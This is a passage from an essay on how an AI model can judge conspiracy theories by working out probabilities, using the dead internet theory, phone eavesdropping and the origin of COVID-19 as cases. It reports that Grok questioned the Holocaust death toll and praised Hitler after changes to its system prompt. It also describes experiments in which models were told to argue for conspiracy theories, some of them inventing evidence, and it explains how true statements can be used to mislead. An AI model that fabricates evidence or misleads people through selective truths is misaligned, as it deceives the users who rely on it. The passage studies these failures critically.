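A theory is at most as probable as its least probable part, so the full dead internet theory can be no more likely than the plot it alleges. Extra detail makes a story more convincing, so people often get this wrong, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

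How much less probable a theory is than its least probable claim depends on how its claims are related. Suppose a theory makes five claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. If they tend to be true together, the chance can be as high as 90%. In the worst case, it is 50%. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which is about how sure AI agents should be of their work, likewise allows multiplying probabilities only when the parts are independent given what is already known.

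Automated fact-checkers often combine their assessments of a theory's parts in other ways. The table shows the results of several rules for an invented theory with three documented claims, each 95% likely to be true, and an alleged plot that is 2% likely to be real.

| Rule for combining the four claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | True |
| Average | 72% |
| Geometric mean | 36% |
| Harmonic mean | 8% |
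| Least probable claim | At most 2% |
| Product, if the claims are independent | 1.7% |

*TRUST Agents* (2026) describes a system that normally follows the logic of a claim but uses a majority vote if it can't parse that logic. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean, because one mistaken label would otherwise ruin a whole text's score, and Magomere and colleagues used the geometric mean as a training signal. Such rules suit some texts, such as a biography that is mostly right despite one wrong date. They don't suit a theory that the government replaced everyone with bots, which isn't mostly right just because bots exist.

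An assistant also has to decide how much a documented claim should raise its confidence in the theory. Bayes' rule gives the answer. If T is the theory and A is a claim that turns out to be true, then

P(T given A) = P(T) × P(A given T) ÷ P(A)

If the theory T entails the claim A, P(A given T) is 1, so confirming A multiplies the theory's probability by 1/P(A). Suppose someone gives the full dead internet theory a 2% chance and, before seeing any figures, gives an 80% chance to the claim that bots make most requests for web pages. When they learn that the claim is true, the theory's probability rises to 2% ÷ 0.8, or 2.5%. The increase is small because they already expected the claim to be true. A surprising confirmation can matter much more. If they had given the claim only a 10% chance, the theory's probability would have risen to 20%. Each confirmation counts only once, so someone who already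 knew the bot figures gains no further reason to believe the theory when a friend mentions them.

We can use the same rule to compare the theory with a rival. Suppose the plot would certainly fill the web with bots, and the ordinary pursuit of money would do so with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a fact favours one explanation over another, is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If these are the only two explanations, odds of 1 to 49 on the plot become about 1.1 to 49, so its probability rises from 2% to 2.2%.

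In the earlier example of a long conversation, five facts with a ratio of 2 each raised the user's confidence from 2% to about 40%. With a ratio of 1.1 each, they would raise it only to about 3%. The ratio depends on how well a rival explanation accounts for the fact, so a user who never thinks of one will greatly overestimate how strongly each fact supports the theory.

Even these small increases are too large if the facts overlap. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tests ways of combining evidence from several paragraphs about a case, including one that gives less weight to paragraphs that overlap. Similarly, ten news stories that quote the same Cloudflare figure are one piece of evidence.

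The best current models do this kind of arithmetic fairly consistently. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the probabilities needed to calculate it. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the calculated one by less than two percentage points on average. Two smaller models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, did much worse on claims made of several linked parts when the evidence came in words rather than numbers, as it does for most theories that people bring to an assistant. In every model, answers tended to be less accurate when the mismatch was large. A developer could therefore use a mismatch as a warning sign without knowing the correct answer, although a model can also be consistent and wrong.

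### A model answer

Suppose a user asks, "Is the dead internet theory real?" An assistant that has gone through the six steps could reply:

> Bots and AI-written text are spreading online, but the claim that the US government has replaced most people with bots is almost certainly false. Bots make more than half of all requests for web pages, according to the network company Cloudflare. Many of these bots collect pages for search engines and AI companies. People probably still write most pages: a 2026 study found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages it sampled, though on over a third of the newer ones. Governments also run fake accounts, and the US military used hundreds to discredit a Chinese vaccine in 2020 and 2021. But the known operations are tiny compared with the internet, and nobody has traced most bots to one operator. Search, advertising and fraud are better explanations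 for most bots. I would reconsider if contracts, witnesses or technical evidence tied bots across rival companies to one agency.

The answer gives its verdict on the whole theory in the first sentence because the user asked for it and may not read any further. That sentence also acknowledges the documented part, so a user who stops there won't think all of it is false. Opening with "Partly" would be accurate but could suggest that the plot is about as likely as not. If the verdict came at the end, two paragraphs of true claims would seem to be leading to a yes.

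The answer then moves from the best-measured claims to the ones closest to the plot. The sentence about the US military is the most likely to be misread, so the answer gives the limits of that evidence immediately afterward, in the same paragraph. An assistant that left out the military would seem to be hiding something if the user already knew about it.

The answer expresses a different level of confidence in each claim. It states the bot figure without hedging and names the source so the user can check it. It includes "probably" when it says people write most pages, because the study's detector makes mistakes and its archive has gaps. It calls the plot "almost certainly false" rather than saying there is no evidence for it, because "no evidence" could also describe a claim nobody has investigated. The evidence against the plot includes traffic and text measurements that show no takeover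 around 2016.

"Search, advertising and fraud explain them better" is the rival explanation. Without it, the user would learn that the assistant rejects the plot but would get no other explanation for why bots are so common.

The last paragraph lists evidence that would be far more likely if the plot were real. If a genuine contract were 100 times as likely under the plot as without it, finding one would raise someone's estimate that the plot is real from 2% to about 67%. Further growth in bot traffic isn't listed because it would also be expected under the rival explanation. Listing the evidence in advance also makes it harder for the assistant to dismiss it if it appears.

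The answer leaves out Meta's AI profiles, the share of bots on social media and Digg's failed relaunch. They are relevant, but they wouldn't change either verdict, and the assistant can discuss them if the user asks.

### Do phones listen in order to target advertisements?

Many people have talked about a product and then seen an advertisement for it on their phone. The theory that phones secretly listen to target advertisements combines three claims: that phones record people who haven't asked them to, that companies sell advertising based on overheard conversations, and that this explains the advertisements people see.

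The first claim is partly documented. Voice assistants wait for a phrase such as "Hey Google" and sometimes mistake other speech for it. In 2019 Apple apologised after reports that contractors had listened to recordings from its assistant, Siri, some made by accident. Fortune (2025) reported that Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit alleging that Siri recorded people without the trigger words and that some conversations reached advertisers. Google agreed to pay $68 million over similar allegations about Google Assistant and denied wrongdoing, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026). The settlements don't establish that recordings were used to target advertisements, so that allegation remains unresolved.

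Cox Media Group, a US media company, appeared to confirm the second claim when it marketed a service called "Active Listening", which it said could target advertisements using conversations that smart devices overheard. The theory predicts such a sales pitch, but so does the rival explanation that marketing companies exaggerate. In May 2026 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the service used no voice data and that Cox and two smaller firms had been reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring the three to pay $930,000 in total. An assistant would have been right to consider the claim somewhat more likely when it saw the pitch, and to change its mind after the FTC's action.

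The remaining evidence is the advertisements. Free Press Journal's *Is Your Phone Listening To You?* says that research has found no evidence of constant audio capture by Android apps, and that searches, locations, purchases and other data help advertisers predict people's interests. Someone who mentions a tent to a friend has often searched for campsites already. People also see many advertisements and remember the uncanny ones. Suppose the probability of at least one eerie match in a month is 0.99 with secret listening and 0.9 with ordinary tracking (both numbers are invented). Getting a match that month is then only 1.1 times as likely if the theory is true, so it is weak evidence of listening.

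A short answer could therefore be:

"Probably not. Voice assistants do sometimes record people by mistake. One company claimed to sell advertising based on overheard conversations, but US regulators said it was reselling email lists. Your searches, purchases and location are enough to explain most of the coincidences."

This answer uses "probably" instead of the "almost certainly" in the answer about the dead internet, because a single company could listen to its own users with far fewer accomplices than replacing most of the internet would take, and because the lawsuits ended without a trial. The verdict would change if an independent test caught a phone sending recordings of private conversations to an advertising company.

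### Long answers, slanted lists and theories that hang together

One objection is that people who ask a short question won't read an answer this long, since even 150 words is much longer than "No". Some evidence suggests that just giving people more facts doesn't help much. In the experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings, a fixed list of facts lowered belief less than a conversation did, but the conversation was also tailored and aimed at persuasion, so length may not explain the difference. Akhter and colleagues leave open whether verdicts on separate parts help professional fact-checkers or just give them more to process, and the same question applies to ordinary users.

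However, an assistant doesn't have to show all its working. It can assess six claims and report on the three that matter to the user, as the answer about phones does in under 50 words. The rest can wait for a follow-up question. *Just the facts* found that concise replies still lowered belief.

A more serious problem is that whoever writes the list can slant it. A believer could split the documented side of the dead internet theory into nine claims, add the plot as a tenth, and say the theory is 90% right. A sceptic could keep the bots as one claim and split the plot into claims about its motive, budget, staff and secrecy. Neither would need to say anything false about any claim. An assistant should therefore never report how many parts of a theory are true.

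A question about one part of a theory can also assume that the alleged plot is real, as in "How does the government control the bots?" *If We May De-Presuppose* reports that questions software generates to check a claim can introduce unverified assumptions like this, and that the wording of a model's instructions can shift its results by 3% to 6%.

An assistant can use probability to partly check how it has divided a theory into claims, because the chance that the whole theory is true doesn't depend on the division. If the assistant gets 2% from one list of claims and 30% from another, at least one of the lists or the judgments is wrong. But this check won't catch an important claim that both lists leave out. The assistant can reduce that risk by using the theory's own words and inviting the user to add anything missing. Even a fair list of true claims can mislead through its emphasis, and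 calculating probabilities won't reveal this.

An assistant can judge each claim separately and still consider how the claims fit together, which is where some theories draw their strength. In 1972 burglars broke into the Democrats' offices, a burglar's bank account held a cheque from Nixon's campaign, and the defendants received payments. Each fact could have had an innocent explanation, and an assistant that dismissed them one at a time would have missed Watergate. The assistant should first ask whether each fact is true, then how likely all of them would be together under each explanation. The second step matters because innocent explanations that are plausible individually can be very unlikely in combination.

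The opposite mistake is to accept a whole theory because each piece has some support. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, call this "patchwork aggregation", in which one document supports the person, another the place and a third the date, but no single event matches all three. Supporters of the dead internet theory make this mistake when they combine Cloudflare's traffic, the Pentagon's fake accounts and Meta's AI profiles into one operation. Dey and Collomosse had small language models divide claims into who, what, when, where, why and how. On one dataset, this lowered a model's accuracy from 89% to 61%, and checking the evidence against the full claim again raised it to 79%. Across all the tests in which splitting lowered accuracy, the second check recovered about half of the loss. An assistant that takes a theory apart should also check the evidence against the whole theory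 before it answers.

Some theories contain very little that needs to be judged separately. Antisemitic theories about finance usually include a few true statements about who founded which bank, but those statements do not support the claim that Jews secretly control finance. Confirming them first would make the theory look more reasonable than it is, so an assistant should start with the central claim and confirm the true details only if the user relies on them.

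## Should an assistant start out sceptical of conspiracy theories?

The calculations for the dead internet theory began by giving the alleged government plot a 2% chance. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory should start with a lower probability just because it alleges a conspiracy. Taylor and Buenting (2010) named the two sides in *Conspiracy Theories and Fortuitous Data*. Generalists hold that conspiracy theories deserve suspicion as a class, before anyone looks at the details, while particularists hold that we have to judge each theory on its own evidence.

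The dispute is only about speculative claims. Cloudflare's traffic figures don't become doubtful because a conspiracy theorist quotes them.

### More and more people in on the secret

The best argument for suspicion comes from Keeley, who doesn't accept the generalist label. His main example is the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One theory holds that agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms knew about the plot, failed to stop it and covered up their failure. At first, only a few agents and their superiors need to be lying. But the FBI investigated and reported no such cover-up, so a believer has to add the FBI to the conspiracy, and then the reporters who must have come across the evidence. Each failed attempt to confirm the theory adds people who must be lying, until the believer has little reason left to trust anyone. Keeley's extreme case is Holocaust denial, because a conspiracy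 that could fake six million deaths could deceive us about anything.

Large conspiracies are also harder to keep secret. Suppose each member has a 1% chance per year of giving the plot away, independently of the others. Ten people would have a 37% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, but a hundred people would have a chance of about 1 in 23,000. The chance for a hundred real people is probably higher, because they don't act independently and fear can keep a whole group quiet.

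This argument applies to theories that have long gone unconfirmed, and has little force against one that is a week old. Keeley also rejects the common complaint that conspiracy theories are unfalsifiable. Unlike physicists studying particles, people investigating a conspiracy may face subjects who hide evidence on purpose, as the Watergate investigators did. He also doubts that any checklist can identify the bad theories in advance. The ones he distrusts contradict an official account, allege sinister motives, connect seemingly unrelated events, involve closely guarded secrets and rely on details that the official account leaves unexplained, but Watergate had all five features too.

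The philosopher Quassim Cassam (2023), in *Conspiracy Theories*, thinks suspicion can start earlier because of how people usually produce these theories. Two professional journalists with a source inside the FBI uncovered much of Watergate. By contrast, Richard Popkin, an eminent historian of philosophy, wrote a book about a plot to kill President Kennedy with no training in forensics or ballistics. Cassam argues that we can be suspicious of a theory like Popkin's before reading it and still examine its evidence. On this view, generalism and particularism are compatible.

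### History is full of real conspiracies

Pigden (2007), in *Conspiracy Theories and the Conventional Wisdom*, gives the best reply. If a conspiracy theory is any theory that alleges a conspiracy, then a rule against believing or investigating them would make much of history unintelligible. We could accept that guards found gunpowder under the English Parliament in 1605, but not that anyone had plotted to put it there. Sometimes every available explanation involves a conspiracy. When Stalin's government put a group of senior communists on trial in 1938, either the defendants had plotted against the state or officials had plotted to frame them.

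Pigden also rejects Keeley's argument, denying that many conspiracy theories require enough lying to undermine our trust in testimony. To show how long an enormous crime can stay hidden, Pigden points out that Hannah Arendt, a well-informed Jewish political thinker, didn't hear about the Nazi extermination programme until 1943 and took another six months to regard it as proven. But the secrecy lasted only a few years, under a dictatorship at war, so the example doesn't make it plausible that a plot could run the internet undetected for a decade.

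A generalist could narrow the definition so that a conspiracy theory must also contradict the official account. Pigden objects that this would make the same belief reasonable in one country and unreasonable in another. In 2003 the British government maintained that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons of mass destruction, while the Iraqi government denied it. By this definition, the claim was a conspiracy theory in Baghdad but not in London. Iraq's denial was correct, but officials made false denials in Watergate and the Iran-Contra affair.

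These examples are good reasons to reject a rule against ever believing or investigating conspiracy theories, but they are compatible with the milder view that such theories should start with a low probability. A journalist can think an allegation is only 5% likely to be true and still spend a month investigating it, because the story would be important if it were true. An assistant can likewise think a theory is unlikely and still look carefully at the evidence.

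### Which theories go in the denominator?

The milder view relies on a base rate, the share of conspiracy theories that turn out to be true. Nobody can calculate that share without first deciding which theories to count. The particularist M. R. X. Dentith argues in *When inferring to a conspiracy might be the best explanation* (2016) that the supposed unlikelihood of conspiracy theories depends on how we define "conspiracy" and "conspiracy theory".

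How many conspiracy theories are true depends on what we count as one. Explanations that involve a secret plan include coups, bribery cases and price-fixing cartels, and many of them are true, but most theories that contradict the experts are false. The fact-checks in earlier sections rated between 70% and 91% of people's theories false or mostly false, but volunteers had brought those theories to a study. Some of the allegations of secret wrongdoing that newspapers investigate would probably fare much better in a fact-check.

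Variants of the same theory cause another problem. Suppose a president died in a plot, and the public invents 100 incompatible versions, each naming a different culprit. At most one can be right, so the success rate is no higher than 1%. Someone who used that rate to judge whether there was a plot at all would wrongly conclude that a plot was very unlikely.

Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, conclude that either side can win by choosing its definition of "conspiracy theory". Particularism is obviously true if the term covers any theory about a conspiracy, and generalism is obviously true if it covers only unfounded ones. They want to separate this argument about words from a real disagreement over how much bad theories have in common. Thorpe and Kallestrup, in *Genuine Generalism*, agree that the current dispute is merely verbal,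 but they revive a more substantive version of it. Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, defend the distinction.

The strength of the evidence affects how much the starting point matters. The table applies Bayes' rule to three starting probabilities. The middle column assumes evidence that is 20 times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false, and the last column assumes evidence that is 1,000 times as likely.

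| Starting probability | After fairly strong evidence | After very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 5% | 51% | 98% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |

People who start with very different beliefs end up nearly agreeing if the evidence is good enough. Most users bring an assistant weaker evidence, and then the answer depends largely on the initial belief.

An assistant should base its initial scepticism on a theory's features, not on the label "conspiracy theory". Noordhof's *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (2025) defends a similar view and identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them. Stokes's *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism* (2018) adds that conspiracy theorising is a social practice with a history, and that its familiar patterns of explanation can give us reasons to reject some new claims. For an assistant,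 the useful features include how many people would have to keep the secret, for how long, and whether rival institutions would all have to cooperate. The plot in the dead internet theory would require many people and rival institutions to keep a secret for a long time. A company that lied about its own bot numbers would need only a few employees to keep quiet, so an assistant should start out much less sceptical of that allegation.

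The assistant must also avoid counting the same reason for doubt twice. If it gives a theory a low starting probability because officials deny it, reading the denial is no reason to lower the probability again.

### Where did COVID-19 come from?

The origin of COVID-19 is a good test because people used one name for several different claims. Doctors found the first known cases in Wuhan, China, in December 2019, and many of the early patients had links to the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. Wuhan also has a laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that collected bat coronaviruses and experimented on them. A laboratory accident was plausible, since the original SARS virus had escaped from a Beijing laboratory in 2004.

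In February 2020 the US senator Tom Cotton suggested that the virus might have come from a laboratory in Wuhan, but acknowledged that there was no evidence for this. *The Washington Post* reported that he was repeating a "debunked" conspiracy theory. One of the scientists it quoted, Richard Ebright, had said only that the virus showed no signs of engineering and that a deliberate release could be excluded. Neither statement rules out an accident with a natural virus, and Ebright later became a prominent supporter of the accident theory. The newspaper corrected its article in 2021, saying that nobody had determined the virus's origin then or since.

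Scientists also overstated the case. That same month, 27 of them published a letter in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan institute, but the letter didn't disclose the funding. In March, five virologists wrote in *Nature Medicine* that they did not believe any laboratory-based scenario was plausible. In 2023 a congressional committee released messages showing that some of them had taken such scenarios seriously a few weeks earlier. They say new evidence changed their minds, which is possible, but the evidence didn't justify such a firm conclusion.

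In April 2020, US intelligence agencies said that the COVID-19 virus was not man-made or genetically modified, but that they were still investigating whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident. An assistant that called the accident theory debunked that spring would have been more confident than the agencies were.

Platforms and agencies changed their positions in 2021. In February, Facebook announced that it would remove claims that the virus was "man-made or manufactured". In March, a joint study by the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the team hadn't investigated the possibility thoroughly enough. In May, 18 scientists called in *Science* for a proper investigation of both hypotheses, President Biden ordered an intelligence review, and Facebook stopped removing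 the claim. These events showed that people had ruled out the laboratory theory too soon, though they didn't show that it was true.

By June 2023, when the US Director of National Intelligence published a summary of their views, the agencies agreed about some of the claims but not others.

| Claim | US intelligence agencies in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| The virus reached people naturally from an animal | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought this more likely |
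| It reached people through a laboratory-related incident | The FBI and the Department of Energy thought this more likely; the CIA and one other agency were undecided |
| Someone had genetically engineered it | Almost all thought not |
| Someone had developed it as a biological weapon | All thought not |

In January 2025 the CIA shifted to favouring a laboratory origin for Covid-19, but with low confidence. In April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June the WHO's expert group on new pathogens concluded that the weight of the available evidence favoured spread from animals. The group couldn't investigate or exclude a laboratory accident, because China hadn't provided the information it had requested. The US agencies draw on much of the same intelligence, so treating their conclusions as independent would exaggerate the evidence.

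### Accident, weapon and cover-up

COVID-19 could have started with a laboratory accident without any conspiracy, although hiding the accident would be one. A laboratory worker could have caught a natural virus without anyone planning it or even noticing. The right base rate for this claim is therefore the share of new outbreaks that start in laboratories, not the share of conspiracy theories that are true. Both shares are low, but the outbreak began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory, which is some evidence for an accident.

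A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on details that experts dispute. It starts with a 2% chance of a laboratory origin and assumes that an outbreak in Wuhan is 20 times as likely if the virus came from a laboratory, which raises the chance to 29%. Assuming also that the cluster of early cases around the market is five times as likely if the virus came from animals sold there lowers the chance to about 8%. But if doctors found that cluster partly because they were looking for patients with links to the market, it might be only twice as likely, and the chance would be 17%.

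Keeley's argument is also weaker against an accident than against a deliberate release. Hiding an accident would have required a few scientists and officials to keep quiet, in a country whose government did withhold data about the outbreak. A deliberate release would have required people willing to start an epidemic in their own city, and a motive for doing so. Stokes points out that accusing people of conspiracy does moral harm. This is another reason for care with the weapon theory, which accuses people of mass murder.

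A generalist who applied the conspiracy label in 2020 would probably have given the accident theory too little credence. Using the same label for both also made the accident and weapon theories seem equally absurd. Particularism does better because it requires someone to look at each claim, but a particularist still needs a source for the starting probability of the accident.

The COVID-19 case only partly supports Cassam's suspicion of amateurs. DRASTIC, an online group with many amateur members, published a 2018 grant proposal in which Daszak's organisation, the Wuhan institute and others planned to insert a particular feature into bat coronaviruses. The virus that causes COVID-19 has a feature of the same type. The US defence agency that received the proposal rejected it, and nobody has shown that the work went ahead. The amateurs had found a real document, which showed that the work was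 planned but not that an accident had happened.

### What an assistant should have said

In the spring of 2020, a well-calibrated assistant could have answered:

"Nobody knows yet. Most new viruses come from animals, so an animal is the most likely source. An accident at a laboratory in Wuhan is possible, and US intelligence agencies are investigating it. I know of no good evidence that anyone made the virus as a weapon or released it on purpose."

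By 2023 the assistant should have known more about both possibilities. Two 2022 papers in *Science* had strengthened the case for the market. One found that early cases, including those with no known link to the market, clustered around it, and the other argued that the virus had jumped to humans at least twice. But nobody had found an infected animal from the market, or any record that the institute had the virus before the outbreak. A good answer would have mentioned both gaps and the split between the agencies, while still calling the weapon theory very unlikely.

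Today the answer should be much the same, with the newer assessments added. An assistant that gives a number should explain where it comes from. In a survey published by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2024, 168 scientists and other experts gave an average probability of 77% to a natural origin and 21% to a research accident. The survey is a reasonable guide to expert opinion at the time, but individual experts differed a lot, and many work in fields whose reputation depends on the answer. The assistant should also check for new assessments before replying, because agencies have changed their conclusions several times.

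All three answers rank the possibilities and rule one out almost completely, so they aren't evasive even though they leave the question unresolved. Their soundness also doesn't depend on how the question is eventually settled. "Debunked" was the wrong word in 2020, even if researchers identify the infected animal next year.

### When should an assistant depart from official bodies?

Anthropic wants Claude to give evidence more weight than official positions, so Claude will sometimes have to contradict experts. Askell and colleagues want it to do this "when it has good reason to", but it is difficult to decide what counts as a good reason.

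One good reason to doubt an official claim is that it is more confident than the evidence behind it. In March 2020, the WHO told the public as a fact that COVID-19 was not airborne. In July, 239 scientists signed an appeal for health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO later accepted that the virus spreads through the air. An assistant in the summer of 2020 should have reported the WHO's position, then said that many specialists disagreed and that opening a window was an easy precaution. It didn't need to suggest that the WHO was hiding anything.

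Official bodies can also contradict each other, in which case an assistant can't defer to all of them. The White House page and the WHO's expert group can't both be right about which origin of COVID-19 the evidence favours. In 2003 the British government said Iraq possessed banned weapons, while United Nations inspectors there were failing to find them. The inspectors had better access, so their reports deserved more weight than the government's assurances.

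An assistant shouldn't ignore official bodies either. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) argues that judging every claim without regard to its source only looks neutral. When people can't check a claim directly, who is making it and what they stand to lose by making it are evidence. For example, the WHO director-general's criticism of the joint study is stronger evidence because his own organisation had helped to organise the study. By contrast, Daszak had an interest in the conclusion of the *Lancet* letter, so the letter was weaker evidence than its list of signatures suggested.

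Current models don't always use sources sensibly. In an experiment that Loi describes, GPT-6 Sol rated the strength of a national-security argument at an average of 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the prompt attributed the same text to College Republicans. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names. The models' written explanations suggest that they sometimes marked an argument down because its supposed source seemed unlikely to make it, although the experiment couldn't isolate the cause. Loi recommends judging the source and the argument separately. An assistant could then say that the WHO is usually reliable but that this argument is weak.

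When an assistant disagrees with an official body, it should say so, give its reasons and state how confident it is. It should be especially careful when a user might act on the answer, for example by refusing a treatment. The assistant may be wrong because it lacks data that the expert body has.

### What happened when xAI told Grok to distrust the mainstream

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows the risk of too much scepticism about official sources. In May 2025 it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and published Grok's prompts. According to one of them, Grok was "extremely skeptical" and did "not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media".

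That same week Grok told a user that mainstream sources put the number of Jews murdered by the Nazis at about six million, but that it was sceptical of the figure "without primary evidence". There is an enormous amount of primary evidence, including the Nazis' own records. Grok later blamed a programming error connected with the unauthorised change, but a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence. The original reply closely resembles the published instruction, which may well have contributed to it.

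In early July xAI added instructions telling Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was posting antisemitic remarks, praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted the posts and removed the line about political incorrectness. In its apology, xAI mostly blamed other instructions, which had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to worry about offending people. The company said these were active for 16 hours and made Grok echo extremist users. The episode therefore doesn't show what the instruction to distrust the media would have done by itself.

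Regardless of these events, the wording is still a mistake. "Do not blindly defer" is sensible advice, and Anthropic's rule has a similar aim, but telling a model to assume that the media are biased lowers its trust in one group of sources without specifying which sources deserve more. On X, the alternative to a newspaper is often an anonymous post, so a model that doubts the newspaper but not the post ends up relying on a worse source.

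Developers can test whether an instruction makes a model better at weighing evidence by asking about topics on which mainstream sources are plainly right, such as the Holocaust, and topics on which they were too confident, such as the origin of COVID-19, where they dismissed a laboratory accident in 2020. If the instruction improves the second set of answers by making the first set worse, the model hasn't become better at weighing evidence.

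## Can accurate statements leave a false impression?

An assistant can weigh its sources sensibly, judge every claim correctly and still mislead the person who asked. Suppose a user wants to know whether the US government is behind the dead internet, and the assistant replies:

"Bots make more than half of all requests for web pages. The US military has used hundreds of fake accounts to influence people. In 2024 the Justice Department acted against a bot farm that used AI to create fake profiles of Americans. Meta has said it expects AI characters to exist on its platforms much as accounts do. In 1973 the CIA's director had the agency's main files on mind control destroyed."

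Each sentence is true and none mentions a takeover, but most readers would take the answer as a yes. The assistant left out that the bot farm was Russian, that the military's accounts were a tiny fraction of the internet, and that the bots researchers can identify mostly belong to competing companies. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classifies paltering as one type of misleading text from language models, separate from unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and empty rhetoric.

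An assistant can also use accurate statements to make a partly true theory seem baseless. Asked about the dead internet theory, it could say that people still write most web pages, that Meta deleted its AI profiles within days and that nobody has produced evidence of a government plot. All of this is accurate, but a reader would conclude that the theory is entirely false, and would be wrong about the bots. Checking each claim separately doesn't prevent misleading answers in either direction, because each claim is accurate.

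### Arguing for false theories with true claims

In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, Costello and colleagues compared how well a model could argue for and against conspiracy theories. (The first version of their paper, from January 2026, had a different title and only three of the experiments.) Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The conversation began with the participant's own description of the theory and typically lasted five to ten minutes. Afterward, the participant rated the theory again.

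In the first two experiments, GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, and it raised and lowered belief by about the same amount. With its safeguards removed, it raised belief by 13.7 points or lowered it by 12.1. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points or lowered it by 12.9.

The third experiment, with 818 participants, required the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief still rose by 4.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory, and fell by 11 among those who heard the case against it. An automated fact-checker with web access rated as false only 5.9% of the model's claims supporting the theories.

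The 4.6-point average understates how much accurate arguments for a theory can raise belief in it, because the model didn't argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In these conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard model had been when allowed to invent evidence, which implies a rise of 7 to 8 points. In a comparison restricted to similar conversations, accurate arguments against a theory moved belief only about 3 points further than accurate arguments for one.

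The model doesn't seem to have needed many false claims to raise belief. A typical conversation contained 10 to 20 claims for the side the model was arguing, so 5.9% comes to roughly one false claim per conversation, and one vivid falsehood might be enough. But belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations that the fact-checker rated most accurate. In the first two experiments, belief rose by 10.7 and 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter, not much less than the average.

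This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers didn't randomly assign conversations to be more or less accurate. The model may have found accurate evidence most easily for theories with some truth in them, in which case part of the rise in belief was justified. The study is also limited as evidence about partly true theories in general, because the fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and few participants discussed one that was substantially true. A partly true theory would give a model more accurate material to select from, but it would also give people better reasons to raise their belief. With a single rating of the whole theory, researchers can't tell whether belief rose because of the model's selection or because of those better reasons.

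Costello and colleagues also describe the third experiment as exploratory because they didn't register its analysis separately in advance. Its participants were on average 11 years younger than those in the second experiment, so the new instruction may not be the only reason for the drop from 11.9 points to 4.6. The third experiment's comparison between arguing for and against a theory is more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other.

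The fourth experiment tested four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to argue for the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Supporting claims rated false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so developers can build a capable model that resists such requests, though three of the four developers here had not. Of the other three models, Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two, with about half their share of false claims. A model that makes more false claims therefore isn't necessarily more persuasive.

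Participants in the fourth experiment were more careful about what they would post. The share willing to post in support of their theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. When they heard the case for it instead, the share rose by less than 9 points with every model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. A false impression from a chatbot may therefore often stay private, which limits its spread but also gives other people less chance to correct it.

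### Local truth and global truth

Costello and colleagues distinguish between an argument's local truth (whether each of its claims is true) and its global truth (whether its conclusion is true). They suggest that the two may be only weakly related. In their first experiment, 26.5% of the model's claims in favour of the theories were inaccurate, but so were 11.8% of its claims against them. A person can argue for a false conclusion with true claims, and vice versa.

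They describe three ways a model can get from true claims to a false conclusion. It can emphasise suggestive facts, omit necessary context, or put true claims side by side so that they seem connected. The answer about the military and Meta does all three. It includes only facts that sound sinister, omits that the bot farm was Russian, and puts the CIA's files next to the bot figures as if they were related.

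Selecting only favourable facts misleads people because they tend to treat the facts they hear as typical. If 5 of 20 relevant facts favour the plot and 15 count against it, someone who drew five at random would get exactly the favourable ones about once in 15,500 tries. But a reader who takes an assistant's list of those five for a fair sample will assume that most of the other facts also favour the plot. The same list would be much less misleading if the assistant said that it included only the evidence in favour.

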